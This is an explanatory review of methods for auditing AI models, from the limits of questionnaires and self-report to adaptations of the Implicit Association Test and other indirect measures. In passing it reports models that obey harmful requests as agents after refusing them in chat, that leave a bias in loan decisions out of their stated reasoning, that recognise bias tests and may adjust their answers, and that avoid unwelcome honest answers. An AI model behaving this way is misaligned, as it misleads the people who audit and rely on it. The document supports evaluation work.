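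The models themselves had not changed between these tests. When allowed to decline, they did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some almost always did so in the dilemmas too. Leaving out those answers helps with the abstract questions, because it removes weak preferences, but in the dilemmas it leaves too few choices to rank anything. Someone who values honesty and kindness equally can be blunt with one friend and gentle with another without contradicting themselves. If they are forced to name a favourite, their later conduct appears inconsistent with that answer.

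The high figure of .7 applies only to a model's firmer preferences. Models also don't reliably follow their own rankings when reminded of them. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's stated ranking into its instructions, its choices often matched that ranking less than before.

### Whether answers carry over to agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers reveal little about how the model will behave as an agent. An agent is a model inside a "scaffold", software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information, and turns its outputs into actions. Anyone who treats the answers as evidence of general safety must assume they hold across different scaffolds and situations.

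The argument concentrates on scaffolds, which change four things:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might say outright that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work this out from an email about a software update, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy.
- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few answers. An agent can combine many small actions that each look harmless.
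- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts, while a questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold can prompt the model to plan, and can store what it has learned for later.

These differences are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show that the answers predict nothing. Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about ability, such as the finding that models solve far more problems when given tools or a planning procedure. A model can become more capable without its goals changing. They also cite more relevant evidence from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents after refusing the same requests in chat.

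Even this shows only that chat answers make models look safer than they are. A questionnaire could still rank models correctly if those that refuse most often in chat also refuse most often as agents. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models both tests and correlate the results. The agentic tasks that Slama and colleagues used come close to this, but they measured performance rather than safety, and there were too few of them to show whether the two rankings agree.

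Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open. For now, it seems fairer to call questionnaires unvalidated for agents than invalid, but that is reason enough not to certify an agent with one. Their objection also applies to indirect measures, since a word-association test in a chat window is at least as far from an agent's work as a questionnaire is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose trying an assessment on models known to have the unwanted tendency, in varied situations and scaffolds, to see whether it detects that tendency.

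### Influences that a model's reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find their motives there. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated method for finding details that sway a model's decisions without appearing among its reasons. They tried it on seven models that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. It works as follows:

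1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and suggests details that might affect the decision, such as gender or writing style. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
2. For each detail, a language model writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the detail and one that removes or reverses it. Another model discards details whose two versions also differ in other ways. This step eliminated 42% of the suggestions.
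3. The tested model decides on the original applications. A language model checks the reasoning, and the program drops any detail that the tested model cites as a reason more than 30% of the time, since that influence isn't hidden.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the program counts the pairs in which its decision flips. If the detail has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test shows how unlikely the observed imbalance would be by chance. The program adds more applications in stages, stopping early if the result is already clear or looks hopeless, and requires stronger evidence when it is testing more details.
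5. At each stage, a language model checks the reasoning in the flipped pairs, and the program drops the detail if the tested model cites it more than 30% of the time. It reports the details that pass this check and have a significant effect.

In one case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as acceptable in the other. Tests using the same method also showed effects of gender and race that several models didn't mention, generally favouring women and minority applicants. One model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job didn't require it.

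To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. However, it can only find details that the first language model generates, and a rewritten application may still differ in unintended ways.

Religion made no difference to most of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, so, like some of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment, the model may often have been right not to mention it. Its reasoning is harder to defend in the pairs where the decision flipped, though some of those flips may be due to chance.

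A model that doesn't mention an influence while deciding might still acknowledge it if asked. The method checks only what the model mentions unprompted, and doesn't ask whether religion affects its decisions. The results therefore show that reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect such influences, but leave open whether asking directly would be.

### When a better question would do

An auditor who finds a gap should try the easy remedies first: asking about the specific behaviour, allowing "depends" as an answer, and trying several wordings. The auditor should then test the behaviour in a separate conversation. The failures of the Big Five mostly call for these remedies. If specific questions still predict behaviour in a new conversation, as they did for honesty about confidence, an indirect measure may add little.

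When a tendency changes from one conversation to the next, as sycophancy did in the card-game study's companion task, neither a better question nor an indirect measure will reveal a stable trait behind it. The auditor has to test the model in the settings where it will be used.

Contreras's result for guardedness is stronger evidence against relying on self-report. The questions were specific, the models answered them consistently, and observers could agree on which models were more guarded, yet the self-reports didn't help identify those models. But an auditor who only wants to know how often a model refuses can count its refusals. An indirect measure is worthwhile when the auditor needs to know the motive, or when the behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. For example, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models prefer to avoid questions where an honest answer would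 be unwelcome. Counting flattering answers wouldn't reveal this preference, because a model that avoids a question gives no answer to count.

The case is strongest when a model's specific answers are consistently wrong about a stable tendency, as with implicit bias. The unmentioned influences on loan and hiring decisions might be another example. To find out, an auditor could ask each model how often changing an applicant's religion or gender would change its decision, then compare the answer with how often the decision actually changes.

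## Building and scoring a timed association test

People find it harder to adjust an answer when they have less than a second to give it, and the Implicit Association Test relies on this. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test with a thought experiment. Suppose you have to say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names. This is easy even when faces and names alternate. If you then swap the responses for the names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, each half is still easy alone, but you would have to slow down considerably to do both without mistakes. The size of the slowdown indicates how strongly you associate the names with the faces.

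### The seven blocks

The IAT uses two keys instead of two spoken words. The original version had five steps. The later standard version splits each combined task into a practice block and a test block, which makes seven. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the blocks for a test about the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush and Al Gore:

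| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 (practice) | 20 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 4 (test) | 40 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 (practice) | 20 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |
| 7 (test) | 40 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |

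One picture or word appears at a time. In the combined blocks, pictures and words alternate, so people have to keep both sorting rules in mind. After a mistake, a red X appears, and the timer keeps running until the person presses the right key. Someone who likes Bush should be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7.

In the first experiment in 1998, 32 students were on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. The easy pairing took about as long as sorting flowers from insects alone, so nearly all of the difference came from the hard pairing slowing people down. In another experiment, 26 white students sorted typically Black and typically white first names, and 25 of them were faster when the white names shared a key with pleasant words. On one questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had expressed either no preference or a preference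 for Black people. (They were also less familiar with the Black names, which might explain some of the effect.)

### From milliseconds to a D score

The race effect averaged 179 milliseconds, slightly more than the effects for flowers and for musical instruments in the first experiment. But it was the smaller effect when Greenwald and colleagues expressed it relative to the variation between people. Which association looks stronger can therefore depend on the unit.

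Raw milliseconds also exaggerate the associations of slow people, who take longer over everything and so have larger gaps between their times. In the election data, the slowest 5% of strong supporters seemed to favour their own candidate about six times as much as the fastest 5% did, but there is no good reason to think that slow people's preferences are that much stronger.

The D score corrects for this by dividing each person's difference by the variability of that person's own times:

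D = (mean time under one pairing − mean time under the other) ÷ standard deviation of all the times under both pairings

The standard deviation measures how widely the times are spread. If someone averages 900 milliseconds under one pairing and 750 under the other, and the standard deviation of all their times is 300, then D = (900 − 750) ÷ 300 = 0.5. Someone who takes twice as long on every trial has a difference of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 600, so D is still 0.5. With D, the gap between the slowest and fastest supporters was about 1.4 to 1, down from about 6 to 1.

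D resembles Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, but D divides by the spread of all the times together, while *d* divides by the spread within each pairing. Because the spread of all the times includes the difference between the pairings, it is a little larger, and D can't exceed 2, however strong the association. In the example, *d* would be about 0.52 if both pairings had the same number of trials.

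### Choices that move the score

The order of the pairings affects the score. In the first experiment, students who did the easy pairing first showed an average effect of 223 milliseconds, against 129 for those who did the hard one first, probably because people carry the first pairing over into the second. Testers usually give half the participants each order, which removes the bias from the group's average but leaves it in every individual score. Extra practice after the keys switch reduces the bias.

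Choosing words and pictures also requires care. Japanese surnames tend to be longer than Korean ones, so when Greenwald and his co-authors tested attitudes towards the two groups, they repeated the test with the Japanese names shortened to match. The average effect was 105 milliseconds with full names and 93 with short ones, which suggests that name length didn't cause the effect. In the first experiment, using 5 or 25 words per category made no noticeable difference.

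Errors affect the score because they take time to correct and are more common under one pairing than the other. Strong supporters of Bush or Gore pressed the wrong key on 12.4% of trials when their candidate shared a key with unpleasant words, but on only 5.5% when their candidate shared a key with pleasant words. Correcting a mistake took about half a second, so including these trials widens the difference between the pairings by roughly 35 milliseconds. If the software doesn't require a correction, the tester can add a time penalty instead.

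Exclusion rules deal with people who aren't really doing the task. Someone who hits keys at random tends to score near zero, whatever their attitude. Greenwald and colleagues recommended dropping people who answer in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of trials, which removed only about 1% of the election sample. They also dropped any single time above ten seconds. A pause of that length would add about 230 milliseconds to the average of a 40-trial block, more than the flower effect. They found that the practice blocks, which testers had been leaving out of the score, correlated better with stated preference (.75) than the test blocks did (.70), and that an equally weighted average of the two correlated best (.77).

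One of their two main criteria for a good scoring rule was agreement with self-report, which seems odd for a test that is supposed to detect what people don't report. They argue that both measures partly reflect the same associations, so a less noisy IAT should agree better with self-report, much as a more precise ruler would raise the correlation between people's height and weight. This is convincing for Bush and Gore, where scores correlated .69 with stated preference even under the old rule. It is less convincing for race (.29) or age (.11), because a rule could also raise the correlation by letting deliberate responding affect the score more. But D also did well on the other main criterion, a low correlation with general speed, which doesn't depend on the assumption about shared associations.

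### Evaluative priming and affect misattribution

Evaluative priming also uses reaction times, but people never sort the groups being studied. Bar-Anan and Nosek (2013), in *A comparative investigation of seven indirect attitude measures*, used a version in which people first practised sorting words such as "paradise" and "poison" into good and bad. A picture of a Democratic or Republican politician then appeared before each word. People had to remember the pictures for a memory test while sorting the words against a deadline. If people sort good words faster and bad words more slowly after Democratic faces than after Republican ones, the tester infers a preference for Democrats.

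The affect misattribution procedure uses people's judgments of Chinese characters that follow a photo, rather than their reaction times. After a patch of visual noise replaces each character, the person says whether the character was more or less pleasant than average. In Bar-Anan and Nosek's version, 48 trials showed a photo from one of the two groups and 24 showed a plain grey rectangle for comparison. Someone who liked 15 of the 24 characters that followed Democrats and 9 of the 24 that followed Republicans would have a score of 25 percentage points, the difference between the two rates.

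Neither task names the groups, so the choice of photos matters more than in the IAT. Bar-Anan and Nosek used photos of little-known basketball players and coaches to measure racial attitudes. Their volunteers reported preferring white people overall, but rated the Black people in these photos more warmly than the white people. The IAT, which displays the labels "White People" and "Black People", showed a preference for white people (*d* = 0.75). The affect misattribution procedure showed a slight preference for Black people (*d* = 0.23), possibly because it measured attitudes towards the individuals in the photos.

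### What reliability means for one score

Bar-Anan and Nosek also estimated how reliable the tests were, using 23,413 online volunteers who each took a random selection of them:

| Test | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| IAT, politics | .93 | .65 |
| IAT, race | .86 | .40 |
| IAT, self-esteem | .82 | .26 |
| IAT, average | .88 | .45 |
| Affect misattribution, average | .69 | .50 |
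| Evaluative priming, average | .57 | .33 |

The averages for the IAT are close to those that Greenwald and Lai reported (.80 and .50). The retest figures are imprecise, since only about 100 people per topic took the same test twice. They are also surprisingly low, given that about half of these people took the second test within an hour of the first. Attitudes towards race or oneself presumably don't change much in that time. More likely, something about each sitting, such as the order of the blocks or how cautiously the person responded, shifts scores on all parts of the test together.

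If scores follow a bell curve and the retest correlation is .50, someone who scores one standard deviation above average can be expected to score only half a standard deviation above average the second time, with about a 28% chance of scoring below average. At .40, the retest correlation for race, that chance is about 33%. The public IAT website used to label each visitor's association as strong, medium, slight or negligible. Someone who came back an hour later could easily have received a different label.

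This matters less to researchers who compare the averages of large groups, where the random part of the scores mostly cancels out. To measure one person, a tester could average several sittings. By the standard formula, four sittings would raise reliability from .50 to .80, although people who have taken an IAT before tend to get less extreme scores.

### Word lists in place of reaction times

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually does about the same amount of computation for each one. The time a reply takes depends mainly on its length, the hardware and how busy the servers are. A model's reaction time for a single word therefore carries almost no information about its associations.

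*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures which labels a model chooses instead of how fast it responds. Its word association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, and asks it to write one label after each word. When GPT-4 had to choose between "girl" and "boy" for 14 school subjects, it gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and "boy" to five of the seven sciences. The score is the sum of these two proportions minus one, 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means every choice goes against the stereotype.

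As with the IAT, small scoring decisions matter. The paper's formula divides by the number of words that received each label, but a worked example in the paper divides by the number of words in each category. Both methods give the same result for the school subjects, but for the worked example the formula would give about 0.35 instead of 0.29.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open Llama family, all since superseded, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average score was above zero for 19 of the stereotypes. The overall effect, calculated from the reported statistics, was about 0.42 standard deviations. In one example, GPT-4 labelled all eight positive words "white" and all eight negative words "black", although it had seemed almost free of bias on standard benchmarks, where it correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of ambiguous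 questions about social groups.

That extreme score may partly come from the format. A model may sort the words neatly, giving one label to each of the two kinds, and then even a weak association is enough to decide which label goes with which kind. "Black" and "white" also have meanings as colours, and the models showed less bias when Bai and colleagues used names of African origin instead.

### From associations to decisions

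Bai and colleagues also wrote a relative decision test to find out whether the associations affect what a model recommends. The model invents short profiles of two people, such as a married couple called Julia and Ben, and says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The models also leaned towards the stereotype on this test, but by only about 0.22 standard deviations, and they refused about 20% of the requests. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science.

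To see whether the first test predicted the second, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tests in a single prompt. A one-point increase in the association score, which is the full range from no bias to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. If a model with a score of 0 made stereotyped decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them about 73% of the time.

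This relation is real, but it is hard to interpret because both tasks were in a single prompt. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" seven times may give Julia the wedding workshop because of those answers, not because of a lasting association. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers about sycophancy matched their behaviour within one conversation but not across two, and the same could be true here. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks to match each association score with a decision, and they acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the word lists.

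### Counting reasoning tokens

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, stayed closer to the original IAT by keeping its two pairings. They used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and counted the tokens in those steps in place of response time. In one condition they told the model always to sort men under "career" and women under "family", and in the other they reversed the rule. In both, they then asked the model to sort a name such as Steve. The instructions fix the correct answer, so the test measures only how much reasoning the model does to reach it.

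Five models took ten such tests, each with 20 wordings of the question. All five used more tokens when they had to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, and four of them did the same on most of the tests about race and gender. OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more tokens for pairings that went against the usual association, and the effect was significant on nine of the ten tests (*d* from 0.53 to 1.26).

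Lee and Lai describe these effects as consistent with research on people, but the two kinds of effect size aren't comparable. The *d* for o3-mini is a difference divided by the variation among one model's replies, which makes it more like a single person's D score. For the large effects in the 1998 experiments, the divisor was the variation between people.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the opposite result on race and gender, using more tokens when the pairing matched the stereotype. It often recognized the test, mentioning "IAT" 1,672 times in its reasoning. Recognition doesn't fully explain the reversal, because most of these mentions came when the pairing went against the stereotype, where Claude used fewer tokens. Claude also refused 21% of the tasks, usually when the pairing matched the stereotype, while o3-mini refused mostly when the pairing went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals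 out of the main scores because refusals tend to be long. Including them would have raised o3-mini's effects on the three race tests from about 0.65–0.7 to about 0.8.

A token count also measures something different from a reaction time. *The First Impression Problem* reports that reasoning models form a quick guess when they see a question, then deliberate for longer if their reasoning conflicts with it. If a model's first guess for Steve is "career" but the correct answer under the rule is "family", the extra tokens could come from such a conflict, much as the hard pairing slows people down. But the IAT gives people little time to deliberate, while Lee and Lai's models were under no time pressure. A high count might reflect a strong association or just a long discussion of whether the task is offensive.

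### How reasoning changes the result

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word association test with and without reasoning, using 15 of Bai and colleagues' stereotypes.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | .41 | .13 |
| Claude | .59 | .18 |
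| Gemini | .52 | .49 |
| Llama | .46 | .46 |

The comparisons aren't equally good. For GPT, Apsel and Jones had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and for Llama they could only ask the model to think step by step. The cleanest comparisons come from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, but the results for these two models conflict.

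A second experiment helps to explain the drop in Claude and GPT. It used words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). The models tended to match words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't reduce this tendency, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to apply the values it learned in training, which cover race and gender but not words like "restore". This resembles the MODE model's account of people, who adjust their responses when they have both a reason and the opportunity. It also means that a low score with reasoning on may show only that the model adjusted its answers on this test.

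### What carries over from people to models

Comparing two pairings carries over well to AI models. An auditor can change only which words go together, and can include a harmless topic such as flowers and insects to check that the method detects an association everyone expects. Some of the IAT's practical problems are also easier to handle with a model. If each trial starts in a new conversation, the model doesn't remember the previous pairing or improve with practice, so the auditor can run thousands of trials in both orders and average out much of the noise that makes a single person's score unreliable.

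Time pressure was the main reason to think that people couldn't easily adjust their responses, and it does not carry over to models. A model choosing labels for a word list can give whatever answers its training favours, as it can on a questionnaire. The test is still indirect, since the model never has to give its opinion of anyone, but a model can probably control its answers more easily than a person can on the IAT.

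It is also unclear what counts as one subject, because the ranking of models depends on whether reasoning is on. Among the four model families Apsel and Jones tested, Claude had the highest average score without reasoning and the second lowest with it.

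## Ruling out other explanations of an indirect score

Someone may sort words faster when "apple" shares a key with "pleasant" because they like apples, because they have heard all their life that apples are healthy, or because the other pairing confuses them for reasons unrelated to fruit. Repeating the test won't show which explanation is right, since any of these causes could produce the same score every time. Psychologists have instead varied one possible cause at a time, and an auditor can adapt most of their experiments to an AI model.

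### Cultural knowledge

Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, gave students an IAT comparing apples with candy bars, then offered each of them an apple or a small Snickers. Over 90% had scores favouring apples, but just over half took the Snickers. Students' ratings of the two foods predicted their choices, but their IAT scores didn't. Karpinski and Hilton concluded that the test picks up associations people have encountered in their environment, whether or not they endorse them.

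They then tried changing the environment. Fifty students took an IAT about young and old people and studied 200 word pairs for a supposed memory test. For half of them, "elderly" always appeared with words such as "love", and "youth" with words such as "murder". On a second IAT, this group's preference for the young had shrunk, while questionnaires showed no difference between the two groups. However, the pairs used the same pleasant and unpleasant words as the IAT, so these students had more or less practised the hard pairing.

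The apple result has a weakness too, because every student did the block pairing apples with pleasant words first, and this order tends to inflate a score. Olson and Fazio (2004) varied the order in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test* and found an average preference for apples of 55 milliseconds, compared with 138 in the original. But a fixed order can't easily explain why the scores were unrelated to what people chose.

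Olson and Fazio blame "extrapersonal associations", things a person knows about an object that don't affect their own evaluation of it. Someone with a severe peanut allergy may know many good things about peanuts, which could make it easier to remember that peanuts and pleasant words share a key. To reduce this influence, Olson and Fazio built a "personalised" IAT with the labels "I like" and "I don't like" and no error messages. On race, the average effect among non-Black students was 167 milliseconds with the new version and 209 with the old one. For a test on apples and candy bars, they also replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with things people disagree about, such as coffee. The new version correlated .69 with self-reports and the old one .09, but each group had only about 30 people.

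The new labels may also have changed the task. Nosek and Hansen report in *The associations in our heads belong to us* that the personalised version encourages people to evaluate the items they are supposed to categorise. Someone who sees "I like" on the screen might sort Bush and Gore by preference instead of by name. The scores would then match self-reports better because the test had partly become a self-report.

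Nosek and Hansen also tested the cultural explanation by asking people what the average person prefers. Across 95 topics and about 100,000 sessions, the IAT's median correlation was .04 with these answers and .36 with people's own stated preferences. People's own preferences also accounted for most of the small correlation between the IAT and their answers about the average person. Karpinski and Hilton had found no correlation between the IAT and stated preferences for apples and candy bars, but in a larger sample of 371 volunteers the correlation was .37.

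This is good evidence that differences between people's scores don't come from differences in their beliefs about their culture. It can't rule out an influence that shifts everyone's score by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the correlations unchanged.

Han, Olson and Fazio (2006), in *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test*, avoided this problem by creating both the attitude and the outside opinion. They gave 123 students cards describing two obscure Pokémon characters, one clearly better than the other. The students then watched two ten-year-old boys state a preference. When the boys preferred the worse character, students rated the boys' judgment as below average, and 94% still chose the better character's card as a gift. Yet these students' average IAT effect was 41 milliseconds, compared with 61 for students who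 saw the boys prefer the better character. Evaluative priming scores did not shift in this way, although the difference between the two tests fell just short of significance. In a second experiment, the boys' opinions did not shift scores on the personalised IAT either.

The obvious rival explanation for a language model's score is its knowledge of how people write. A model that writes "boy" after "physics" may favour boys, or it may only be reproducing a common pattern in text. An auditor can start by giving the same test to the version of the model that existed before it was trained as an assistant. If the pairings are the same, they probably come from the text the model first learned from. They could still do harm. Nosek and Hansen argue that an association belongs to anyone whose thinking it influences, wherever it came from.

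An auditor could adapt the Pokémon design by inventing two products, training a copy of the model to promote one, and then showing the copy reviews that rate the other more highly. If the score shifts toward the second product while the copy keeps promoting the first, the test is measuring what the copy has read.

### Categories that stand out

In most pairs of categories, one stands out more. Unpleasant words tend to stand out more than pleasant ones, and old-fashioned names may stand out more to students than modern ones. People might find it easy to use the same key for unpleasant words and old-fashioned names because both stand out, even if they have nothing against old people.

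In *Figure-Ground Asymmetries in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, Rothermund and Wentura (2001) tested this with 16 people. They first found the usual effect with old and young names and good and bad words. Then they replaced the good and bad words with neutral words and meaningless strings of letters, and one pairing was still easier than the other. In a second experiment, with eight people, the usual effect reversed after participants had spent time searching for young names, which presumably made those names stand out. Both samples are very small, but *Underlying processes in the implicit association test* (2004) reports a longer series of experiments in which IAT effects also depended on salience, even when the researchers held associations constant.

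In *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and colleagues used earlier validity evidence and new studies to defend the view that IAT scores reflect what the categories mean rather than how noticeable they are. The two accounts are hard to separate because people often notice what they dislike. Salience could even explain why IAT scores match political preferences, if supporters of each candidate find the rival more noticeable, though this explanation seems less natural for candidates than for old and young names.

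With a model, a label might stand out because it is rare or because it comes first in the prompt. The auditor can reverse the order of the labels, then replace the pleasant and unpleasant words with neutral words, half of them common and half rare. If the model still assigns the rare words to one group, some of its original score probably didn't reflect evaluation.

### Speed and task switching

In the easy pairing of an IAT, someone who likes flowers and dislikes insects can press one key for everything nice and the other for everything nasty, without working out whether each item is a flower, an insect or an ordinary word. In the hard pairing, they have to keep switching between two sorting rules. People who switch slowly therefore tend to get larger effects than people with the same attitudes who switch quickly.

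In *Method-Specific Variance in the Implicit Association Test*, Mierke and Klauer (2003) found that scores in milliseconds contained stable differences between people that were unrelated to the topic. They also produced IAT effects with categories that had no association beforehand. Of the corrections they tried, the D score worked best. It reduces the influence of skill, but some may remain.

The same problem affects tests that count a model's reasoning tokens or errors. A weak or long-winded model may struggle with any rule that goes against habit. An auditor can measure this difficulty with a harmless reversal, such as filing even numbers under "odd". If that adds as many tokens as pairing women with "career", the tokens added by the gender pairing are poor evidence of gender bias.

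### Faking

The IAT is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but people can do it. Röhner, Schröder-Abé and Schütz (2011), in *Exaggeration Is Harder Than Understatement, but Practice Makes Perfect!*, asked people to fake their scores. Lowering a score was easier than raising it, and practice helped.

The simplest way to fake a score is to slow down deliberately when the pairing is easy, which makes the person unusually slow compared with their other blocks. Cvencek and colleagues (2010) used this slowing to identify 75% of the people whom researchers had told to fake. Röhner and colleagues later found that people's methods varied with whether they were trying to raise or lower their score and with what they knew about the test, so a single warning sign will miss some faking.

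Models don't need to control their timing to fake a score, and some recognize the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, repeatedly mentioned the IAT in its reasoning. To see what faking looks like, an auditor can tell the model to fake a preference for insects over flowers and record how its answers and reasoning change. The auditor can then look for the same changes on the sensitive topic, and repeat the test in a disguised form, such as a request to sort entries for a crossword. If the bias appears only in the disguised test, the model was probably adjusting its answers in the recognizable one.

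A score can also reflect an honest guess about what the tester wants. Han, Czellar and colleagues point out that survey researchers work hard to remove ambiguity from their questions, while researchers using indirect measures have paid less attention to how people interpret an unclear task. A model given a list of words and two labels, with no explanation, also has to interpret the task. Giving it several explanations of the task would show how much the score depends on that interpretation.

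### The same change, opposite results

Researchers often use indirect tests to find out whether something has changed an attitude. In *When the method makes a difference*, Deutsch and Gawronski (2008) showed that this is risky, using evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. In both tests, they flashed two words before each target instead of one. They drew the words from the same lists and showed each for 133 milliseconds.

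In evaluative priming, where people quickly judge whether a target word is good or bad, the second of two flashed words had a detectable effect only when one was nice and the other nasty. In the affect misattribution procedure, where people judge a Chinese character, the second word had more effect when both were nice or both were nasty. A researcher could therefore conclude that contrast strengthens people's reactions or that it weakens them, depending on which test they used.

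Deutsch and Gawronski explain this by how each test works. In evaluative priming, a flashed word makes people start to press a key, which helps or hinders the correct response. A contrasting word shown beforehand draws attention to whether the second word is good or bad, which strengthens that word's effect on the response. In the other test, people mistake their feelings about the flashed words for feelings about the character, so two words that evoke similar feelings have a larger combined effect.

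To check whether the reversal came from the tests or from evaluation itself, they repeated both experiments with a neutral question, whether the target was animate or inanimate, and found the same opposite patterns.

Suppose an auditor adds a warning against bias to a model's instructions, and the model's score on a word list falls. The model may have become less biased, or the warning may have made it alternate the labels more evenly. The auditor should repeat the comparison with a test that requires a different kind of response, and give the warning before a neutral sorting task. If the neutral pairings become more even too, the fall in the original score may have little to do with bias.

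### What zero means

Even a test free of all these influences would need a scale that people can interpret. Blanton and Jaccard (2006), in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, object that nobody has established where an IAT score places someone on the underlying attitude. A score of zero means only that the person was equally fast under both pairings, and a D of 0.6 need not mean twice as much bias as 0.3.

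Claims about how common bias is depend heavily on where zero is placed. In one of Nosek and Hansen's samples, 142 students had an average race score of 0.47 in favour of white people, with a standard deviation of 0.37. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 90% of the students were above zero. If shared cultural knowledge or salience adds 0.3 to everyone's score, the true neutral point is 0.3, and only about 68% were above it. These claims also depend on the test. Olson and Fazio report that about 80% of white participants appear negative towards Black people on the IAT, compared with about 50% on priming measures.

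Greenwald, Nosek and Sriram replied in 2006 that IAT scores gain meaning from their relations with other measures and with important behaviour. Such relations can show that higher scores go with more bias, but they can't show which score is neutral, because a correlation is the same wherever zero is set. To find the neutral score, researchers have to look at the scores of people who behave neutrally. Blanton and colleagues tried this in 2015 with data from published studies and found that such people tended to score above zero.

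An auditor can do the same by giving models pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The association scores of models that treat both versions alike show the neutral point for that kind of decision. If those models average 0.2 on a word association test, a score of 0.2 is not a sign of bias in hiring, even though zero is the neutral point in the test's formula.

### People or situations

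Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, question whether the scores describe individuals at all. A person's IAT score changes a lot between sittings, yet the average for a city or university hardly moves. They argue that the test measures which associations come to mind easily at that moment, and that this depends mostly on the person's surroundings. People in the same place share many of those surroundings, so the average stays nearly the same while individual scores fluctuate.

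Connor and Evers (2020) reply in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that ordinary measurement error would produce the same pattern. Suppose a single test has a reliability of .50 and only 5% of the true variation in bias is between cities. If researchers test two separate samples of 1,000 people in each city, the two sets of city averages will correlate at about .96, because averaging largely cancels out errors and individual differences.

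The high agreement between parts of the IAT within one sitting doesn't settle the dispute, because the order of the blocks, like the surroundings, can shift the scores for the whole sitting.

Connor and Evers also used university data to examine what would happen if each university expelled the students who scored as most biased on the IAT. If bias comes from the situation, the remaining students should soon be as biased on average as the whole group was. The data did not support this prediction. *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* also supports the view that bias reflects stable characteristics more than passing states. It reanalyses a study in which 93 students took several tests of racial bias on four occasions, two weeks apart. One lasting factor accounted for about 22% of the variance in a single standard IAT score. This suggests that individuals differ in a stable way, though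 most of the variance comes from something else.

An auditor can run identical copies of a model in twenty contexts, such as a medical chat, a coding task and a political discussion, whereas psychologists can't put the same person in twenty cities at once. Testing ten models in all twenty contexts would separate the influence of the model from that of the context. If the models keep roughly the same ranking everywhere, the scores reflect differences between models. If all ten scores rise and fall together, the context matters more. If the ranking changes between contexts, a score from the medical chat is weak evidence of how biased the model will be when it writes code.

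## Using inkblots and ambiguous pictures: the rise and failures of projective testing

Projective tests let people answer however they like, unlike timed association tests, which give them two keys, one correct answer and very little time. The tester shows someone an inkblot or a vague picture and asks what it looks like or what is happening in it. Because no answer is correct, testers hope that differences between answers come from differences between people.

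### The projective hypothesis

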